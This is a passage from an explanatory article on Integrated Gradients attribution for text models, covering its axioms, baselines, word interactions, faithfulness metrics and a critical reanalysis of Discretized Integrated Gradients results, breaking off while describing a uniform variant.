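# Integrated Gradients for Text: Attribution over Discrete Words and Interactions between Words

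## How Integrated Gradients works and why text is a difficult input

Integrated Gradients (IG) explains a single output of a neural network by giving each part of the input a number, called an attribution, for how much that part contributed to the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method at Google in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) and tried it on image, text and chemistry networks.

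A text classifier usually outputs the probability of a class, and the attributions show which words raised or lowered it. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, describe a comment moderation classifier trained on Wikipedia comments. It gave "I am gay" a 0.915 probability of being toxic, against 0.085 for "I am straight", and IG assigned most of the higher score to the word "gay". In a network that classifies questions by answer type, Sundararajan and colleagues found that "how many" raised the score for a numeric answer, which is sensible, and that "charles" raised the score for a yes/no answer, which is an accident of the training data.

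IG was introduced with a mathematical argument for trusting its attribution scores. That argument suits inputs that can vary smoothly, such as the brightness of a pixel, but words are discrete. Much of the work on IG for text tries to address this mismatch or to recover information that a list of word scores leaves out.

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of numbers learned in training, and computes its output from these vectors. In a model with 768 numbers per embedding, six tokens become 4,608 numbers. Tokens are discrete, so no token lies one per cent of the way from "good" to "bad". But the numbers in an embedding can change by any amount, and the gradient measures how fast the output changes when one of them changes slightly. Gradient methods for text therefore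 work on embeddings and translate the results back to words at the end.

### From the gradient to Integrated Gradients

In a linear model the contribution of an input is easy to read off: multiply its value by its coefficient. The obvious counterpart for a neural network is to multiply each input value by the gradient there. But the gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input, and Sundararajan and colleagues use a function of one variable to show how badly that can go wrong:

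f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Here ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat after that. Suppose the baseline, or neutral reference input, is x = 0 and the actual input is x = 2. The output changes from 0 to 1, and only x can have caused the change. But the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so gradient times input assigns x an attribution of zero.

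Real classifiers can saturate in the same way. Once a review contains enough praise to push a model's predicted probability of a positive label close to 1, a slight change to any one word barely affects that probability, so every word looks unimportant. Liu and Avci give this saturation as the main reason to collect gradients along a whole path.

IG does so along the straight line from baseline to input:

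IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the model's output, x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and i is the index of one number in the input. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves from the baseline to the input. The attribution is the average gradient along this line times the distance xᵢ has moved. For the function above, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the rise in the output.

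A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m interpolation points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, m

Integrated Gradients computes the gradient at m evenly spaced points on the line between a chosen baseline and the input, averages these gradients, and multiplies the average by the difference between input and baseline. In the Stanford lecture slides *Analysis methods in NLP*, Potts applies this procedure to the ReLU function with points 0.02 apart and gets approximately 1. Coarser grids are less accurate. If one counts the gradient at the kink as zero, four points give 0.5, ten give 0.8 and a hundred give 0.98.

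The number of points a network needs depends on how sharply its output bends along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the true value, though their translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to check that the attributions add up to the change in the output, and to increase m if they do not. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) used 8 points for models that take both images and text. That is below the 2017 range, but only the check can show whether it was too few for those models.

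For text there is one more step, since the formula gives a score to every number in every embedding and a reader wants one score per word. The usual practice, which Liu and Avci follow, is to add them up:

Attribution of token t = Σⱼ IGₜⱼ, where j runs over the numbers in the embedding of t

Because the sum keeps the signs, the token scores still add up to the total change in the output, as *Real Images, Worse Judgments* points out. Some implementations lose this property by using the length of a vector instead, as the variant of IG in *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) does. Suppose a token's embedding had two numbers, with attributions +3 and −2. The signed sum is 1, which means the token slightly raises the output. The length is about 3.6 and has no sign, so a word that counts against the prediction looks the same as one that supports it.

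### Axioms, path methods and uniqueness

Sundararajan and colleagues did not rest their case on experiments. They had found that the tests they could think of failed to separate a bad attribution from a model that was itself misbehaving. So they wrote down properties that any reasonable attribution ought to have and looked for methods that have them:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.
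- Sensitivity: if input and baseline differ in one place only and the outputs differ, that place gets a non-zero attribution; a variable that the function ignores gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, whatever their internals.
- Linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their attributions.
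- Symmetry: if swapping two variables never changes the function, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

Gradient times input fails sensitivity, as the ReLU function shows. IG has all five properties, but it has company. Nothing in the idea of collecting gradients requires a straight line. Let γ(t) be any smooth path that starts at the baseline when t = 0 and reaches the input when t = 1. The corresponding path method gives variable i the score

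∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(t))/∂xᵢ × (dγᵢ/dt) dt

and IG is the case where γ is the straight line. Every path method satisfies completeness. Adding the scores over all i gives the total change in F along the path, and that change depends only on where the path starts and ends. Completeness is therefore no help in choosing between paths.

Two toy models, the sum x1 + x2 and the product 2·x1·x2, show that the choice matters. Both rise from 0 at the baseline (0,0) to 2 at the input (1,1), so there are 2 units of credit to divide between x1 and x2 in each case.

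For the sum function, the gradient is (1,1) everywhere, so IG gives (1,1). For the product function, the gradient with respect to x1 is 2·x2. On the straight line both variables equal α, so this gradient is 2α, and its integral from 0 to 1 is 1. The same holds for x2, so IG again gives (1,1). The product function's scores change if the path moves x1 first and x2 second. While x1 moves, x2 is still 0, so the gradient with respect to x1 is 0 and x1 gets a score of 0. While x2 moves, x1 is already 1, so the gradient with respect to x2 is 2 and x2 gets a score of 2. Reversing the order changes the scores from (0,2) to (2,0). The sum function gives (1,1) on all of these paths.

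So IG gives the two functions the same attributions, and for the product function the credit depends on the choice of path, which has nothing to do with the model. An equal split looks fairer than (0,2), and the symmetry axiom requires it here. It is harder to determine whether symmetry and the other axioms require a straight path in general, and the answer has changed since 2017.

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight-line path in two steps. They took from the economics of cost sharing a theorem that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the part of sensitivity that assigns zero to variables that don't affect the output. Then they offered a proof that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Neither step holds as stated. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*,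 showed that the cost-sharing result does not apply to neural networks without changes. Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas had already found other paths that preserve symmetry. These paths follow the straight line whenever two variables share both their input value and their baseline value, which is the only case the symmetry axiom covers, and depart from it otherwise.

In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls as the variables move from their baseline values towards their input values without reversing direction. They prove that, for smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and zero attribution for variables that don't affect the output are exactly the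 averages over paths on which no variable reverses direction. This large family includes IG and also the Shapley value, which averages over every order in which the variables could switch, one at a time, from baseline to input.

The two can disagree sharply. With baseline 0 and both variables at 2, the function x1¹⁰⁰·x2 equals 2¹⁰¹. The Shapley value splits this evenly. IG divides it in proportion to the exponents, 100 parts to x1 and 1 part to x2. (The same rule gives the even split for the product function, where both exponents are 1.)

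Lundstrom and Razaviyayn need stronger assumptions to single out IG, and they find four sets that work. The easiest to picture starts with methods that use a single steady path. IG is the only one of these that satisfies symmetry and gives attributions that don't depend on units, so that switching a model's temperature input from Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves them unchanged. Another set includes an axiom of proportionality: when the output depends only on the total of the inputs and the baseline is zero, each input receives credit in proportion to its size. A third compares gradients between variables, and the last starts from the exponent rule above.

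These theorems repair the claim that IG is unique, but they support choosing IG only for someone who finds the extra axiom compelling. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality looks more natural for dividing investment returns than for explaining models, and they doubt that any single attribution method is best. The axioms also leave a gap for text, because they do not refer to the model's training data and so do not require the points on the path to be inputs that the model can handle.

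### Three difficulties with text

**Points between embeddings are usually not words.** A point halfway between a black image and a photograph is a darker photograph, but a point halfway between the embeddings of "good" and a padding token usually doesn't correspond to any word. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, argue that such points can be far from every word in the vocabulary. They are out-of-distribution inputs, and their gradients may not reflect anything the model does with real sentences. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, adds that IG moves all the words at once, so even if each blended vector meant something by itself, the whole sentence might mean nothing, or something quite different from the original.

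In the finite sum, only the last interpolation point (k = m) is the actual sentence, so with 50 points, 49 of the 50 gradients in the average come from somewhere else. The completeness check doesn't detect this, because the gradients add up to the right total on any path if the points are dense enough. A user can follow the 2017 advice and see the sums agree even when most of the averaged gradients come from points the model never saw in training.

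Researchers disagree about how much damage this does. *Jacobian Scopes* reports that IG does poorly on large language models but can work where the path stays in distribution. To address this in smaller models, Sanyal and Ren bend the path so that it passes near real words, and Enguehard moves one word at a time.

**No token clearly represents the absence of information.** Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline that scores near zero and carries no signal. For object recognition, a black image does this well and is also a valid input. For text, they recommend the all-zero embedding. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of length zero represents the least important word possible. They acknowledge that this embedding is not a valid input to a text network.

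The choice of baseline affects every score, because attributions explain only the difference between the model's outputs for the review and the baseline. Suppose a sentiment model gives a film review a 0.95 probability of being positive, and gives a baseline of neutral tokens 0.70. The word scores then add up to 0.25. They don't account for the other 0.70, although a reader who sees the highlighted review will probably think the colours explain the whole prediction.

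In practice, people build the baseline from the model's existing special tokens. The baseline in *Real Images, Worse Judgments* keeps the fixed template around the user's text and replaces that text with padding tokens, or with the end-of-text token if the model has no padding token. Padding is a questionable way to represent missing text, because its embedding may be untrained and could happen to lie close to that of a real word. Enguehard prefers the mask token, which models such as BERT learn to treat as a gap to fill, but GPT-2 and some other models don't have one.

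A more radical answer is to train the model to handle missing words. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe such a model from their company, Guide Labs. It is trained to restore randomly masked tokens, so an input with masked words resembles its training data. Most large language models are trained only to predict the next token from the previous ones, so their training doesn't prepare them for masked inputs.

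**Word scores hide interactions.** An interaction is the part of a joint effect of two or more words that is not the sum of their separate effects. A main effect is the part of a word's contribution that does not depend on the other words. For two variables and a baseline of zero, one can compute the interaction from four outputs:

F(1,1) − F(1,0) − F(0,1) + F(0,0)

This is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 for the sum function, which consists entirely of main effects, and 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2 for the product function, which consists entirely of interaction. Yet IG gives both functions the same scores, (1,1).

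The sum function is a rough model of two words of praise that each raise a review's score whatever else the review contains. The product function is closer to an idiom, where neither word affects the score unless the other is present. A reader who sees two highlighted words cannot tell which case applies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives an example from fact-checking, in which a model compares a claim about someone named Rodney with a passage of evidence. Token scores can mark "Rodney" as important, but showing that the prediction depends on the match between the name in the claim and the same name in the evidence requires a score for the pair.

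Sundararajan and colleagues said in their conclusion that Integrated Gradients does not address interactions between inputs. Changing the path or baseline cannot fix this by itself, because the output is still one number per word. A text with n words has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and a list of n word scores has no entries for them.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and the deletion scores

If we cannot show from the axioms that IG works on text, we need experiments, and we must first decide what they should measure. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computes, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to people. Researchers had often conflated the two. In their example of why the difference matters, a judge receives a model's forecast that a defendant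 will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is persuasive but wrong about the model, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because people who rate a highlighted sentence compare it with their own reasons for the answer, and the model may have reached the answer differently. They argue that better decisions by users are not evidence of faithfulness either, and imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg also think it pointless to ask whether or not a method is faithful, because any explanation simplifies and so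 a counterexample always exists. They find it more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

The common way to test faithfulness is to interfere with the text. Its simplest form is occlusion, which scores a word by the change in the output when one removes it or replaces it with a neutral token:

Occlusion score of word w = p(x) − p(x without w)

Here p is the probability of the class the model predicted for the full text x. A large positive score means that removing the word sharply lowers this probability, and a negative score means that removing it raises the probability. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) developed this approach for language, erasing words, phrases and parts of the model's internal representations. *AISA* (2026) applies the formula to written narratives in a safety system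 for highway construction.

Occlusion is an attribution method, and a deletion test uses the same operation to judge other methods. The test removes the set r of words that a method ranks highest, or keeps only r, and measures how the prediction changes. The last column below assumes that the model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.90 on the full text, 0.30 without r, and 0.85 on r alone.

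| Score | Formula for one text | Better when | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-odds | log [p(x with r replaced by padding) / p(x)] | lower (more negative) | −1.10 |
| Comprehensiveness | p(x) − p(x without r) | higher | 0.60 |
| Sufficiency | p(x) − p(r alone) | lower | 0.05 |

Researchers average each score over a set of texts. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) introduced comprehensiveness and sufficiency in this form in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. Comprehensiveness tests whether the method found all the words the model needed, and sufficiency tests whether the words it found are enough by themselves. Sufficiency is negative when the model is more confident given only those words than given the full text.

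The name "log-odds" is misleading because the formula compares probabilities, not odds. The metric also has no lower limit, so a few texts on which the probability falls almost to zero can dominate the average, whereas comprehensiveness can never exceed 1.

The size of r is up to the experimenter. DeYoung and colleagues average over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, while Sanyal and Ren use the top 20% alone, and so does Enguehard. Raw numbers from different papers are therefore not always comparable, even when the score has the same name. (Anyone who checks the formulas should also know that Sanyal and Ren print comprehensiveness with its two terms the wrong way round. Their description and results treat higher as better, in line with the table.)

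The benchmark shows on real data that the more plausible of two attribution methods can be the less faithful. On movie reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared attention weights, which govern how much a network draws on each token, with LIME, which perturbs the text many times and fits a simple model to the results. Attention agreed better with the passages people had marked, scoring 0.417 against LIME's 0.280 on a measure of ranking quality. LIME had higher comprehensiveness, at 0.187 against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores. The two were almost level on sufficiency, at 0.093 for LIME and 0.097 for attention. Someone choosing by eye would probably have picked attention, even though it was less faithful by the comprehensiveness test.

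Deletion tests may produce texts that are out of distribution, which has led to a separate dispute about whether the tests are sound. Like the word scores they evaluate, they also do not account for interactions between words. Jacovi and Goldberg note that such tests assume that the parts of the input contribute independently. The toy models show how this assumption can fail. Removing x1 from the sum function lowers the output from 2 to 1, which matches the IG score of 1. Removing x1 from the product function lowers the output from 2 to 0, twice the IG score. Removing only x2 has the same effect, so the two drops add up to 4, although the output was only 2 to begin with.

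## Discretized Integrated Gradients: a path that passes near real words

Discretized Integrated Gradients (DIG) adds up gradients along a path, as IG does, but bends the path to pass near real words. It does this to avoid the out-of-distribution blends of word and padding token that lie along IG's straight line. Sanyal and Ren presented the method in November 2021 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

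DIG usually beat IG on deletion scores in the paper's experiments. The evidence that it did so because its path was closer to real words is much weaker, and some of the paper's results count against that explanation.

### The sum and the monotonicity condition

IG's interpolation points are evenly spaced, so its finite sum multiplies every gradient by the same small step. On a bent path the steps differ, and DIG multiplies each gradient by the step that belongs to it:

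DIGᵢ(x) ≈ Σₖ ∂F(p(k))/∂xᵢ × (pᵢ(k+1) − pᵢ(k)), for k = 1, …, m

Here p(k) is the k-th point on the path, counted from the baseline, and i is the index of one number in the input. Each word has its own path, but all the words move at the same time, so p(k) contains the k-th point of every word in the sentence. If the points are evenly spaced on the straight line, every step equals (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)/m and the formula is the same as the one for IG, except that it takes the gradient at the other end of each step. A token's score is again the sum of the scores of the numbers in its embedding.

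The path must be monotonic, which means that no number may reverse direction on the way from baseline to input. For any two points with j < k:

x′ᵢ ≤ pᵢ(j) ≤ pᵢ(k) ≤ xᵢ if x′ᵢ ≤ xᵢ, and the same with every sign reversed otherwise

Sanyal and Ren impose this condition because they think the finite sum is valid only on paths that meet it. Enguehard disputes this in an appendix, arguing that the sum also approximates the Riemann–Stieltjes integral, a more general integral that allows a path to double back. Completeness still holds on such paths.

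The condition is still useful because it guarantees the non-decreasing positivity axiom of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn. A path that overshoots can violate the axiom because it can produce negative terms on the way back.

As a path method, DIG also satisfies linearity and implementation invariance. But bending the path can change how much credit each word gets for an interaction. For example, in the function 2·x1·x2, x1 and x2 might belong to different words, whose paths put them at 0.2 and 0.6 at the halfway stop. The combined path then goes from (0,0) through (0.2, 0.6) to (1,1).

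On the first leg, each variable gets 0.12. On the second leg, x1 increases by 0.8 while x2 averages 0.8, which adds 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.28 to x1's score. Over the same leg, x2 increases by 0.4 while x1 averages 0.6, which adds 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 to x2's score. The totals are 1.4 and 0.6, whereas IG gives 1 and 1. For the sum function, DIG still gives 1 and 1. So where words interact, DIG's scores depend partly on which other words happen to have embeddings near the path.

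### How the algorithm chooses its points

To measure how far a path strays from the vocabulary, Sanyal and Ren define the word-approximation error (WAE). For a word w it is the average distance from an interpolation point to the nearest real embedding:

WAE(w) = (1/m) × Σₖ min dist(p(k), v), where the minimum is over all embeddings v in the vocabulary

The WAE of a sentence is the average over its words. A path that stopped only at real words would have a WAE of zero, but real words rarely line up so that every number moves in one direction. The algorithm therefore picks a real word and then adjusts it. It works backwards from the input word to the baseline, and repeats two operations:

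1. AnchorSearch looks through the K nearest neighbours of the current word and picks one of them, the anchor.
2. Monotonize keeps each number of the anchor that lies between the current point and the baseline. It replaces every other number with a value that lies 1/m of the way from the current point to the baseline.

The result of Monotonize is the next interpolation point. Written out for the j-th number, with current point w, baseline w′ and anchor a:

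cⱼ = aⱼ if aⱼ lies between w′ⱼ and wⱼ; otherwise cⱼ = wⱼ − (1/m)(wⱼ − w′ⱼ)

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, the input word is w = (1.0, 0.8), the baseline is (0, 0), the anchor is (0.7, 0.9) and m is 4. The anchor's first number, 0.7, lies between 0 and 1.0, so Monotonize keeps it. Its second number, 0.9, is larger than 0.8, so Monotonize replaces it with 0.8 − (1/4)(0.8 − 0) = 0.6. The new point, c = (0.7, 0.6), is not a real word and lies 0.3 from its anchor. IG's corresponding point would be (0.75, 0.6).

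The next round searches among the neighbours of the anchor (0.7, 0.9), because the algorithm has lists of neighbours only for real words. Sanyal and Ren say that the anchor now takes the place of w. Replacing w with the anchor in both the search and Monotonize would break the monotonicity condition. If the next anchor were (0.6, 0.85), both of its numbers would lie between the old anchor and the baseline, so Monotonize would not change it, and the second number would go from 0.6 back up to 0.85. Monotonize therefore has to measure from c. It then replaces 0.85 with 0.6 − (1/4)(0.6) = 0.45, and the path continues to (0.6, 0.45).

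AnchorSearch comes in two versions. Greedy applies Monotonize to every candidate and picks the one that moves the least. MaxCount picks the candidate with the most numbers already in range, even if its other numbers are far outside it. Suppose the only candidates in the first round above had been (1.01, 0.81) and (0.7, 1.5). Greedy would take (1.01, 0.81), because the correction moves it by only 0.33, compared with 0.9 for the other. MaxCount would take (0.7, 1.5), because it has one number in range, while both numbers in (1.01, 0.81) are slightly too large.

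For n words, the search takes time proportional to n × m × K. A computer can process words and neighbours in parallel but must find the points on each path one after another. K was 500 in the main run with DistilBERT on the SST2 dataset.

### How DIG compares with IG

Sanyal and Ren tested DIG on BERT, its smaller version DistilBERT, and RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but a different training recipe. They used three versions of each model, each fine-tuned on a different dataset to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Two of the datasets, SST2 and Rotten Tomatoes, contain single sentences, and the third, IMDB, contains full reviews. They explained the models' predictions for all 1,821 SST2 test sentences and for a random sample of 2,000 texts from each of the other two datasets.

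The baseline was the padding token, and the deletion scores were based on the top 20% of words. The comparison included IG, gradient times input, and two methods related to IG. DeepLIFT passes differences in activation, rather than gradients, back through the network, and GradientShap combines gradients with Shapley values.

Each cell below gives the results for IG, DIG with Greedy, and DIG with MaxCount, in that order.

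| Dataset | Model | Log-odds (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | WAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST2 | DistilBERT | −0.950 / −1.222 / −1.259 | 0.248 / 0.310 / 0.307 | 0.275 / 0.237 / 0.241 | 0.344 / 0.229 / 0.227 |
| SST2 | RoBERTa | −0.738 / −0.756 / −0.826 | 0.222 / 0.218 / 0.227 | 0.250 / 0.215 / 0.238 | 0.669 / 0.460 / 0.439 |
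| SST2 | BERT | −0.670 / −0.879 / −0.777 | 0.237 / 0.292 / 0.272 | 0.396 / 0.374 / 0.377 | 0.302 / 0.249 / 0.173 |
| IMDB | DistilBERT | −0.446 / −0.878 / −0.795 | 0.182 / 0.319 / 0.296 | 0.224 / 0.133 / 0.152 | 0.379 / 0.256 / 0.255 |
| IMDB | RoBERTa | −0.733 / −0.683 / −0.470 | 0.226 / 0.198 / 0.121 | 0.084 / 0.100 / 0.213 | 0.708 / 0.484 / 0.470 |
| IMDB | BERT | −0.641 / −1.152 / −0.995 | 0.107 / 0.221 / 0.195 | 0.295 / 0.240 / 0.245 | 0.333 / 0.287 / 0.190 |
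| Rotten Tomatoes | DistilBERT | −0.424 / −0.501 / −0.467 | 0.208 / 0.257 / 0.231 | 0.189 / 0.184 / 0.190 | 0.348 / 0.329 / 0.230 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | RoBERTa | −0.368 / −0.393 / −0.361 | 0.149 / 0.148 / 0.133 | 0.317 / 0.294 / 0.332 | 0.677 / 0.465 / 0.444 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | BERT | −0.789 / −1.056 / −0.874 | 0.203 / 0.267 / 0.237 | 0.418 / 0.416 / 0.430 | 0.305 / 0.251 / 0.178 |

On SST2 with DistilBERT, the log-odds improved from −0.950 with IG to −1.259 with DIG. Replacing IG's top words with padding cut the probability of the predicted class to about 39% of its original value (as a geometric average), and replacing DIG's top words cut it to about 28%. In this setting the two methods were about equally good at finding the top 5% of words. DIG's advantage grew as the test removed more words, then levelled off.

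Sanyal and Ren conclude that DIG outperforms the other methods on all metrics in eight of the nine settings. Their tables support this only for log-odds. Even if we take the better version of DIG separately for each score, it wins on comprehensiveness in seven settings and on sufficiency in five. It wins on all three scores in only four settings: the three with DistilBERT, and RoBERTa on SST2. With BERT, gradient times input had better sufficiency than DIG on every dataset, although it is the simplest method and the one that fails when a model saturates.

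When DIG is compared only with IG, the results depend on the model. Greedy beat IG on all three scores in all six settings with DistilBERT and BERT, sometimes by a wide margin, but it did not win on all three scores in any of the three RoBERTa settings. On IMDB with RoBERTa, IG beat both versions of DIG on every score.

The RoBERTa results also changed when Enguehard reran the comparison with the same padding baseline. On IMDB the order reversed, with log-odds of −0.626 for DIG and −0.499 for IG. On Rotten Tomatoes the log-odds reversed the other way, to −0.346 for DIG and −0.360 for IG. It is safer to say that DIG has no reliable advantage on RoBERTa than to say that it does worse there.

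Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, left DIG out of their comparison of attribution methods for this reason and because of the computation it requires. They chose ordinary IG to explain BERTAgent, a tool built on RoBERTa that measures how strongly a text expresses the pursuit of goals.

Sanyal and Ren also ran a study with human raters. They picked 50 sentences of 5 to 25 words from SST2, with DistilBERT as the model, and another 50 from Rotten Tomatoes, with BERT. For each sentence, raters saw the model's prediction and three highlighted copies, one each for DIG, IG and GradientShap, with stronger colours for larger attributions. The raters ranked the copies by how well the highlights justified the prediction. DIG had a better average rank than IG on both datasets, with p-values below 0.001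 and 0.0001.

Sanyal and Ren do not report how many annotators took part in the study, they used the better version of DIG for each dataset, and they did not include RoBERTa. A more fundamental limitation is that the raters judged how well the highlights justified the prediction, which in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms is plausibility, not faithfulness. Sanyal and Ren describe the result as showing that people find the explanations trustworthy, and it shows little more than that. They print ten example sentences and acknowledge that IG's highlights look more sensible than DIG's in three of them.

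### Whether closeness to real words explains the gain

DIG's paths were closer to real words than IG's in all nine settings. On SST2 with DistilBERT, for example, DIG's WAE was 0.227, about a third lower than IG's 0.344. If closeness makes gradients informative, paths with lower WAE should tend to get better deletion scores.

The two versions of DIG differ only in how they choose the anchor, so comparing them tests whether a lower WAE brings better scores. Greedy is designed to minimise WAE one step at a time, but MaxCount had the lower WAE in all nine settings, while Greedy had the better log-odds in seven of them. The contrast is sharpest with BERT, where MaxCount's WAE was about 30% lower than Greedy's on every dataset but its scores were worse on all three metrics. On Rotten Tomatoes with DistilBERT, Greedy's path was hardly closer to real words than IG's (a WAE of 0.329 against 0.348),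 but Greedy still beat both IG and MaxCount.

Sanyal and Ren report a correlation between WAE and log-odds for each setting. Lower is better for both, so their explanation predicts a positive correlation. The correlation averages 0.32 across settings, or 0.45 without the one setting they count as a loss.

| Model | Correlation on SST2 | Correlation on IMDB | Correlation on Rotten Tomatoes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
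| BERT | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| DistilBERT | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.21 |
| RoBERTa | 0.00 | −0.68 | 0.22 |

Each of these correlations is computed from only three points, one each for IG, Greedy and MaxCount. With three points, a correlation must exceed 0.997 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Even the 1.00 for DistilBERT on SST2 falls short, because it is about 0.996 when computed from the published scores. Sanyal and Ren call the relation weak and say it is hard to tell whether it is causal.

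In a more informative experiment on DistilBERT, Sanyal and Ren chose anchors at random instead of searching for them. One variant drew them from the whole vocabulary, and the other drew them from the current word's neighbours. Both variants still applied Monotonize, and their log-odds are averages over five runs.

| Path | SST2 | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IG | −0.950 | −0.446 | −0.424 |
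| Random anchor from the vocabulary | −1.217 | −0.834 | −0.474 |
| Random anchor from the neighbours | −1.247 | −0.854 | −0.460 |
| DIG, better version | −1.259 | −0.878 | −0.501 |

Using random words from the whole vocabulary achieves 86% of DIG's gain over IG on SST2, 90% on IMDB and 65% on Rotten Tomatoes. The last row slightly overstates DIG's performance, because it shows whichever version scored better on the test data. The other version did no better than random words on any dataset. On IMDB, MaxCount scored −0.795, worse than random words at −0.834. On SST2, Greedy scored −1.222 against −1.217 for random words, a difference much smaller than the variation between random runs.

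Sanyal and Ren conclude from this experiment that neighbours make better anchors than arbitrary words, which holds on SST2 and IMDB but not on Rotten Tomatoes. They also take the success of random words as evidence that staying close to the vocabulary helps, whichever words are involved.

The random paths probably do not stay close to real words. A randomly chosen word need not lie between the current point and the baseline. If the three embeddings were independent draws from one distribution, only about a third of the word's coordinates would fall between the other two, and Monotonize would overwrite the rest. The resulting point could be far from the chosen word. WAE would show whether the paths stay close, but the comparison gives only log-odds for the random variants.

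The pattern is similar when K, the number of neighbours searched, varies. For MaxCount with DistilBERT on SST2, log-odds were −1.263 with 30 neighbours and −1.259 with 500, although WAE was much higher with 30 (0.310 against 0.227). The best log-odds, −1.277, came with 100 neighbours, where WAE was 0.276.

These results suggest that bending the path this way helps with DistilBERT and BERT, but that closeness to real words explains little of the improvement. WAE may be a poor measure of what matters, because it measures each word separately and doesn't capture whether the words make sense together. Sanyal and Ren acknowledge this and suggest that future methods should account for the meaning of the whole altered sentence. The gain may also come partly from how coarsely DIG approximates its integral.

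### Why more points make the sum less accurate

Increasing m brings the sum of the attributions closer to the change in output with IG, but moves it further away with DIG. The table shows the average completeness error, which is the gap between that sum and the change in output as a percentage, for DistilBERT on SST2. DIG uses MaxCount.

| m | IG error | DIG error | IG log-odds | DIG log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
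| 10 | 8.1% | 2.3% | −0.984 | −1.252 |
| 30 | 3.4% | 4.9% | −0.950 | −1.259 |
| 100 | 1.2% | 9.8% | −0.933 | −1.258 |
| 300 | 0.7% | 11.0% | −0.940 | −1.242 |

For IG, a larger m puts more points on the same line, so every step shrinks and the sum approaches the integral. For DIG, m is the number of stops, so a larger m adds anchors and changes the path. The steps need not all shrink, because the distance from a word to its neighbours depends on the vocabulary, not m. Sanyal and Ren attribute the growing error to the difficulty of approximating an integral along a longer path.

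Their remedy is to fix the path first and refine it afterwards. Up-sampling inserts the midpoint between every two consecutive points, which roughly doubles their number without changing the route. In the two-number example, the midpoint between w = (1.0, 0.8) and c = (0.7, 0.6) is (0.85, 0.7). One can repeat the operation as often as needed. Starting from m = 30:

| Rounds of up-sampling | Completeness error | WAE | Log-odds |
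| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.9% | 0.227 | −1.259 |
| 1 | 3.7% | 0.230 | −1.229 |
| 2 | 2.8% | 0.232 | −1.184 |
| 3 | 1.9% | 0.233 | −1.181 |

Each round of up-sampling reduces the error and leaves the path about as close to real words as before, but log-odds get worse. After three rounds, DIG has lost a quarter of its lead over IG. Sanyal and Ren consider the change marginal and doubt that the smaller error causes it. But the path is the same in all four rows and only the accuracy of the sum differs, so some of DIG's measured advantage in this setting seems to come from the inaccurate sum rather than the path. Sanyal and Ren chose their settings to keep the average error below 5%, and the version without up-sampling just meets that limit.

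### Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients

AnchorSearch doesn't ensure that the path progresses evenly towards the baseline, or prevent the anchors from straying. With m = 30, there are 28 stops between the word and the baseline. If Monotonize has to replace the same number at every stop, each replacement covers one thirtieth of the remaining distance. About 39% of the original distance is left after the last stop, and the path covers it in a single jump.

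Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, make uneven spacing their main objection to DIG. They work at the bank Wells Fargo, and they propose a variant, UDIG, that uses IG's straight line as a guide:

1. Place equally spaced points on the straight line from the baseline to the input word.
2. Around each point, collect the nearest words in the vocabulary and pick an anchor from among them with Greedy or MaxCount.
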